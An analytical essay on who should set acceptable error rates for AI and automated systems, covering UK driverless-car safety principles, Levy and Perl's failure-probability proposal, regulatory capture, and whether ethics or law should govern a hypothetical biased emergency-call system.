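The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) found that workshop participants wanted the government, not industry, to set the standard. They distrusted information that came directly from manufacturers and put most trust in independent certification and real-world safety data. The department commissioned six workshops, two each in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. Participants watched a video, questioned experts and sorted examples of driving and of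 safety evidence.

Participants broadly accepted the "careful and competent" standard once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's, though they found the phrase ambiguous. They described the standard in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and had a limited grasp of crash rates. They often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the example road incidents they discussed.

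The workshops are useful evidence of how people reason about the standard, but participants weren't choosing freely among the commissions' three options, because the standard's wording was already in the Act. Some participants may also have accepted a stricter standard than the one they will get. The researchers recommended explaining it as the standard of "only" the very best drivers, whereas the government's draft principles compare the cars with British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and obey the traffic rules, a much larger group.

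The department published those draft principles on 17 June 2026. The ten principles cover matters such as obeying traffic law, responding to hazards and not disproportionately raising the risk to any group of road users. The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the Act allows. The department decided against a higher standard mainly because nobody has defined one or found a way to measure it, and because exceeding a planned UN regulation that uses the same benchmark would place extra demands on developers and delay the cars' safety benefits.

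The first reason is weak, because Britain could have defined a higher standard much as the Dutch vehicle authority has. The department itself notes that, for one kind of automated system, the Dutch authority defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The argument about delay is better, and resembles RAND's case for early deployment, but it needs estimates of how long the delay would be and how many more crashes the lower standard would allow.

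The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because trials in Britain are too small to show whether a car has met one. The arithmetic supports this for deaths. Britain has about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles, so by the rule of three a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe, more than twice the distance Waymo had covered without human drivers by June 2026. But injuries are much more common, and the Act requires the government to report every year on how the cars perform. Those reports could be used to check a target for injuries, even if such a target is no use for approving the first cars.

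The consultation ran until September, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of the minister's announcement, *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026). ITS UK, the transport technology association, supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asked for clear definitions and objective metrics. MPs debated the rules on 25 November, and two days later Salisbury's *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (2026) still described the principles as a draft. In a parliamentary answer, *Driverless Vehicles*, the minister Simon Lightwood (2025) gave the second half of 2027 as the date for full implementation of the Act.

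Passengers in London may be riding in driverless cars before then. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported in October that companies hoped to start services by the end of the year. The national government issues the permits, and the city's transport authority has one opportunity to consent or refuse. The committee wants the city to license these services instead, and isn't convinced that safety results from American cities will apply on London's complex roads.

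### Levy and Perl's proposal

Levy and Perl propose separating the value judgement from the engineering. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of conditions in which the system must work. Engineers then check that the system's probability of failure does not exceed δ in those conditions. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which society sets knowing that some people who obey it will still crash. Because δ is public, neither the developer nor the tester can relax it unnoticed.

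Their example is an emergency braking system that has to recognise pedestrians. Engineers take n images that the system classifies correctly and add simulated glare, scratches on the lens or sensor noise. For each image, they estimate the probability that such changes would make the system miss the pedestrian, and they average these estimates. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this average understates the true average by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²).

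For 99% confidence, that chance has to be at most 0.01, so n must be at least ln(100)/(2t²). If the measured failure rate is zero, showing that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 2.3 million images, which is feasible with a large collection of pictures. But Levy and Perl use aviation's limit of one in a billion, which by the same formula would take 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. At a million images a second, the test would last about 73,000 years. Counting failures in pass-or-fail trials would be faster but still require about 4.6 billion trials without a failure. The method is therefore much more useful for common errors than for rare ones.

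It also tests only images that the system gets right to begin with. A pedestrian that the system misses in perfect conditions doesn't count towards δ, and neither would the 148 fractures that the Taipei detector missed. An authority that wanted to protect pedestrians or patients would have to limit those errors separately.

Rudner's problem also arises in the engineers' half of the work. Requiring 99% confidence is a judgement about how often to risk certifying a dangerous system, so the authority should set that number too. But these are faults in the details, and the basic division of labour doesn't depend on this particular test.

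### Can a public authority choose well?

Levy and Perl say the authority should choose δ publicly and be able to defend the number to the people affected, but they don't specify how to choose it. One danger is regulatory capture by the industry the authority oversees. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and a congressional inquiry in 2020 criticised the resulting conflicts of interest. Aviation's strict numerical limit didn't help when the people checking a design worked for the company that wanted it approved.

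Britain's transport department both regulates driverless cars and promotes them. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, Wolmar (2026) complains that ministers have been enthusiastic without any informed national discussion, and questions the transport secretary's claim that the cars will create 38,000 jobs. The department's worry about delay may be justified, so its decision not to go above the minimum standard doesn't prove regulatory capture. But "careful and competent" is vague enough that officials could apply it more leniently over time without rewriting it, which would be harder with a published number.

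An authority may also know too little to choose a sensible limit, δ. Setting it too low keeps out systems that would save lives, while companies may treat a high limit as permission to stop improving. For a fracture detector, officials could start from hospital records of how often radiologists miss fractures, then revise the limit as results came in. They have no such records for a frontier model that might help someone build a weapon, so a limit of one in a million would imply far more precision than the evidence supports. It would be more honest to require particular tests and safeguards until better estimates exist.

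Public disagreement is harder to resolve. The British workshops suggest that asking people to name an acceptable probability would be nearly useless, because most don't think about safety that way. An authority could instead ask how bad one kind of error is compared with another and let analysts work out the threshold. Suppose half the public thinks a missed fracture is 5 times as bad as a false alarm and the other half thinks it is 20 times as bad. The first view implies flagging a scan when the probability of a fracture is above 1/6, or about 17%, and the second implies a threshold of 1/21, or about 5%. Analysts can't calculate which view is right, so someone has to choose, and the losing side should at least be able to see the reasons and challenge them later.

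### Dividing the decision

The best argument for letting developers and doctors set acceptable error rates is their expertise. They know which errors are likely, what each safeguard would require and how a change in one part of a system affects the rest. But they can know how often a detector misses a fracture without knowing how many missed fractures would justify an extra hour of a radiologist's time. Experts are best placed to set out the options and estimate their consequences, and their estimates should carry great weight even if somebody else chooses the error rate.

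Accountability is a reason to let elected governments set acceptable error rates, because voters can remove a minister but not a member of Waymo's Safety Board. It can also distort a minister's judgement. The families of people killed by an approved car can complain, but nobody can identify the people a delayed car would have saved. A minister who wants to be re-elected may therefore be too cautious, although Britain's choice of the lowest permitted standard suggests that ministers don't always give in to this pressure.

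Consent matters most when people can't avoid the risk. Someone with acne can decline Nolla's system and see a doctor instead, so an informed patient's willingness to use it is a strong reason to allow it. Pedestrians in London can't opt out of the risk from driverless cars, and giving each of them a veto would keep all cars off the road. The closest substitute for individual consent is a decision by a body that answers to the people exposed. This supports giving London more say over where and when driverless cars may run, though a separate crash limit for every city would be hard to test.

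Conflicts of interest are the strongest reason not to let one organisation both set error rates and check them. A developer wants to sell its system, a hospital wants to save staff time, and a ministry may want jobs and investment. It would be better for a public authority to set a limit on serious harm to people who can't opt out, and for independent testers to check whether systems stay within it. Developers and hospitals could then choose their own thresholds below that limit, where their knowledge is most useful. This is close to what the workshop participants wanted. Britain could do it for injuries from driverless cars within a few years, once the cars have driven enough miles to measure the injury rate.

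## Should ethics or law supply the governing principles?

An authority that sets a limit on serious harm needs principles for choosing it, and the obvious sources are moral philosophy and existing law. These can lead to different conclusions about a system that is lawful and saves lives overall but harms people who never agreed to it.

The imaginary emergency line is a good test case. It cuts deaths from slow responses in a city of a million from 100 a year to 40, but deaths rise from 10 to 25 among the 100,000 residents whose accent it often misunderstands. Suppose a statute lets cities use any "reasonably safe" system, and an official tester approved this one because total deaths fall. The courts have rejected a discrimination claim, the city can't yet provide human operators for the minority alone, and nobody asked the minority for consent.

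### Ethics first

People who put ethics first would say that the tester's approval doesn't settle the matter, because "reasonably safe" means little until somebody makes a moral judgement. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave part of the reason in *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he wrote that general words have an "open texture". A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it may not settle whether a child can ride an electric toy car there, so an official has to choose. Hart saw the same problem in the duty to take "due care". People want to prevent serious harm without giving up too much else, and they often don't know how much they would give up until a particular case forces them to decide.

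Legal words still have some clear meaning on Hart's argument. Everyone would agree, for example, that an emergency line that never answered was not reasonably safe. Hart also thought that officials could settle unclear cases by considering social aims and earlier decisions, without first identifying the correct moral theory. But officials can't avoid a moral choice about the emergency line, because approving it means accepting 15 more deaths in one group in exchange for 75 fewer in another.

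The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further and argued that moral principles are already part of the law. One of his examples was *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), in which a car's steering apparently failed and the buyer's wife was hurt. The buyer had signed a contract that limited the manufacturer's liability to replacing defective parts. No established rule clearly prevented the company from relying on the contract, but the New Jersey court refused to enforce the limit, partly because it thought courts should not help anyone take unfair advantage of others.

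Dworkin argued that judges should read the law in the way that fits past decisions and makes the best moral sense of them. One judge using this method could decide that the city owes all its residents equal concern, so "reasonably safe" means reasonably safe for each group. Another could decide that equal concern means counting every death equally, which favours the AI system. Dworkin thought that hard cases usually have a right answer, but the city would still need a way to decide which judge had found it.

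The other argument for putting ethics first is that imposing a risk can be legal and still be wrong. A British study had linked asbestos to lung cancer by 1955, but the most common form of asbestos remained legal in Britain until 1999. An employer who waited for a ban would have exposed workers to a known danger for decades.

But ethics can't supply an agreed number. If majority deaths stay at 15, a utilitarian would prefer the AI system to human operators if it caused fewer than 85 minority deaths a year. A follower of Rawls would allow at most 10, so that nobody faced a higher risk than before. Ethics has no means of enforcement either. A company that breaks its own moral code may lose customers or staff, but nobody can fine it for that alone.

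### Law first

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that people need law because they have to act together even though they disagree about justice. A city has to decide how to answer emergency calls, and it can't run one service for utilitarians and another for followers of Rawls. A vote gives each person's opinion equal weight and produces one answer that binds the losers too.

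The majority may vote for its own safety. The AI system cuts each majority member's yearly risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 60,000, which gives 900,000 people a selfish reason to approve it. Waldron later distinguished between the people who lose a vote and the people whose rights are at stake. If many majority members vote against the system out of concern for the minority, the two groups are different, and the losers may simply have a different view of justice. If the vote splits by accent, the minority has good reason to call the result tyranny. Waldron's argument assumes that most citizens take one another's rights seriously, and he accepts that this may not hold for a minority that faces widespread prejudice.

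Even a fair vote doesn't fully explain why the losers should obey. Governments can secure obedience without deserving it, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes authority that people generally accept from authority that is justified. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. Under his "service conception", an authority is legitimate if following its instructions helps people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than following their own judgement would. An arbitrator, for example, considers the reasons on both sides, and the decision then replaces the parties' own views about what to do.

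This is a good reason for a hospital manager to follow a competent safety regulator, which sees results from hundreds of hospitals, but a weaker one for an AI developer that knows more than the regulator. Raz accepted such exceptions, suggesting that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety. But experts may still need a common rule when their actions affect one another. For example, driverless cars from two companies need the same rule about which car gives way.

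Critics doubt that good decisions are enough to make an authority legitimate. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test doesn't capture what makes a democratic government legitimate. Suppose a panel of engineers would choose slightly better safety limits than an elected council. Raz's test favours the panel, but residents could fairly complain that they had no say. Raz also requires that people be able to know an authority is legitimate, and Placani uses this condition to criticise his theory in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. The city's residents could hardly know this about the tester if it kept its error rates for different accents secret.

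Law has a further advantage over moral argument because it can provide redress. *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* uses "redress" to mean the ways people can contest an AI system's decisions, change the outcome or seek compensation. As in Hansson's leukaemia example, it may be impossible to tell which 15 of the 25 minority deaths each year the emergency line caused, so a statute could create a fund for all 25 families. If the city valued each of the 15 extra deaths at $14.2 million and the fund split the total equally, each family would receive about $8.5 million.

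People can't use these rights unless they can find out what went wrong and get help. A family won't sue, for example, if it never learns that the software misheard a call. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, lists the difficulty of tracing harm, uncertain liability and the lack of effective remedies among the problems with existing protections. The NYU Center on International Cooperation (2026) adds that people will depend on local courts, lawyers and legal aid to enforce AI rules.

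### Where law falls short

Laws often take effect after the systems they govern are already in use. The EU's AI Act treats systems that sort emergency calls as high-risk, but its rules for them don't apply until December 2027. A European city could therefore switch on the emergency line before that date without having to meet those rules. Discrimination and liability law would still apply, but mostly after somebody had died.

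National borders also weaken the law, because a company can offer a chatbot in countries that have no AI law, and a victim there may have no practical way to sue it. In UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), Alex Sobel, who chairs the British committee, said that no country has an approach to AI law that is fit for purpose. On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted its first resolution on AI and human rights without a vote, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?* This suggests that governments can agree on general principles, but the council's resolutions aren't legally binding.

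Lobbying can also distort the law. Suppose a rule forced the emergency line's developer to fix the accent problem, at a cost of $20 million a year. Preventing 15 deaths would be worth $213 million, or about $2,100 to each member of the minority. The residents have much more at stake in total, but the company has far more reason than any one resident to hire a lobbyist. Its lobbyists might also be right about some things, such as how long the fix would take, so legislators can't simply ignore them.

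### Ethics limits, law chooses

A third position is that ethics should rule out some options and a fair legal procedure should choose among the rest. People then need to agree only on which options are intolerable, not on which is best. But they may disagree even about which are intolerable, because they are unsure which moral theory is right.

The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, lists nine rival principles for deciding when a risk is acceptable, and examines ways to choose between options without knowing which principle is correct. The best developed is to maximise "expected choiceworthiness". The decision-maker estimates how likely each theory is to be right, scores each option under each theory, and adds up the scores weighted by those probabilities. Van de Poel gives an invented example of a government choosing a Covid-19 policy:

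| Option | Utilitarian (30% likely) | Social justice (50%) | Libertarian (20%) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 |

The full lockdown wins with 31 points (0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.2 × 0). It also wins if the government follows the theory it finds most likely. If the government uses only each theory's ranking of the options, with 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third, the partial lockdown wins. If it chooses the option whose lowest score is highest, it should have no lockdown.

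The scores are also a problem because different theories have no common unit. Doubling the libertarian scores wouldn't change the ranking within that theory, but having no lockdown would then win with 38 points. Van de Poel also objects that a weighted score doesn't give the public a proper reason. A government that closes schools should be able to say, for example, that it is protecting vulnerable people, and not just that a calculation gave 31.

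Van de Poel prefers deliberation, in which decision-makers treat the theories as sources of reasons that may all matter, imagine how each option could turn out, and try to avoid outcomes that are unacceptable on any credible theory. Uncertainty is itself a reason to take extra precautions, look for new options and make decisions that people can revise later. This is good advice, but somebody still has to decide which theories are credible. If a theory that forbids every imposed risk counts as credible, it will rule out every option.

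Even a short list of theories rules out both of the emergency line's original options. Utilitarians would reject the human operators, and followers of Rawls would reject the AI system. Van de Poel accepts that this can happen. If people must decide anyway, they may have to look for the least unacceptable option. For instance, the city could approve the AI system for one year, pay the bereaved families and require the developer to retrain it on the minority's speech. Utilitarians would probably agree, and Hansson might too if the minority got a fair share of the benefits. A follower of Rawls could still object to 15 extra deaths during that year.

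### Human rights as the limit

Human rights are a promising source of moral limits because many countries have already written them into law. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* proposes that researchers focus less on machines and their biases and more on who is harmed, how, and what would reduce the harm. For the emergency line, this would mean comparing expected deaths among callers with different accents before launch, instead of looking only at the total.

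Domino and Weedon (2026) make a related criticism of the debate about frontier AI in *Who Is AI Risk For?*. They argue that people choose which harms to name, measure and address, so an AI risk is not simply an objective property of a model. When companies and officials treat risk as a technical problem, they tend to neglect rights, accountability and remedies. One of their examples is a US government directive that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026. The public discussion focused on the model's capabilities and risk thresholds, although the government had given no clear process or standard of evidence for its decision.

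Their criticism is fair, though technical measurement and rights depend on each other. Without error rates for each accent, the minority could not show that the city was treating it unequally. Rights can also conflict. The minority can appeal to equal treatment and the right to life, but the 75 majority members the system saves each year have a right to life too. European human rights courts usually ask whether unequal treatment has a legitimate aim and is proportionate to it. The city might pass that test while it had no better option, but its case would be much weaker once it could hire operators for the minority or retrain the system.

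### Acceptable is not the same as trustworthy

The legal half of the arrangement needs a fair procedure, and critics doubt that the EU's AI Act provides one. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, criticise the European Commission's 2021 draft for treating an AI system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. Developers would mostly judge this themselves, before the system went on sale. Laux and colleagues argue that trustworthiness requires repeated checks, communication and accountability, and that the institutions doing the checking must also deserve trust.

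A regulator still has to make a yes-or-no judgement about whether a system may go on sale. The criticism is stronger against the label. In Europe, the emergency line would eventually carry the CE mark, which shows that a product conforms to EU rules. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* treats the mark as a stand-in for trustworthiness, but members of the minority would have good reason to distrust the system because it puts them in greater danger.

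Outside auditors could help, but Laux and colleagues point out that under the draft, developers would pay their auditors and could often choose them. An auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Laux and colleagues also warn that people may trust a system more because a human supervises it, even if the supervisor has little effect on its decisions.

Regulators can't solve this by asking the public which errors it minds most. In a study that Laux and colleagues review, people judging software that predicts reoffending were more troubled when it missed a future offender than when it wrongly predicted a crime. That is the reverse of Blackstone's view that convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. Lawmakers should know what the public thinks, but a popular preference can still be unfair to the people harmed by the errors.

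### Known principles, missing institutions

In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an October address to AI researchers, Pope Leo XIV (2026) said that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known and that the most urgent need is for institutions to put them into practice. He called for shared standards, independent oversight, and ways to challenge decisions and remedy harm, especially internationally.

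Considerable evidence supports the first part. In 2019 Jobin, Ienca and Vayena reviewed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines and found that more than half mentioned transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, although they interpreted them differently. But known principles can conflict. Avoiding harm favours the emergency line as a whole, while fairness to the minority counts against it. The institutions the pope wants would therefore have to choose between principles as well as apply them.

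For that reason, the binding decision about the emergency line should be a legal one, but provisional and within moral limits. An elected council could approve the one-year arrangement after hearing from the minority, publish its reasons and the deaths in each group, and let an independent court hear challenges. The approval should expire automatically, so that the city has to justify the risk again and the developer has a deadline for fixing the accent problem.
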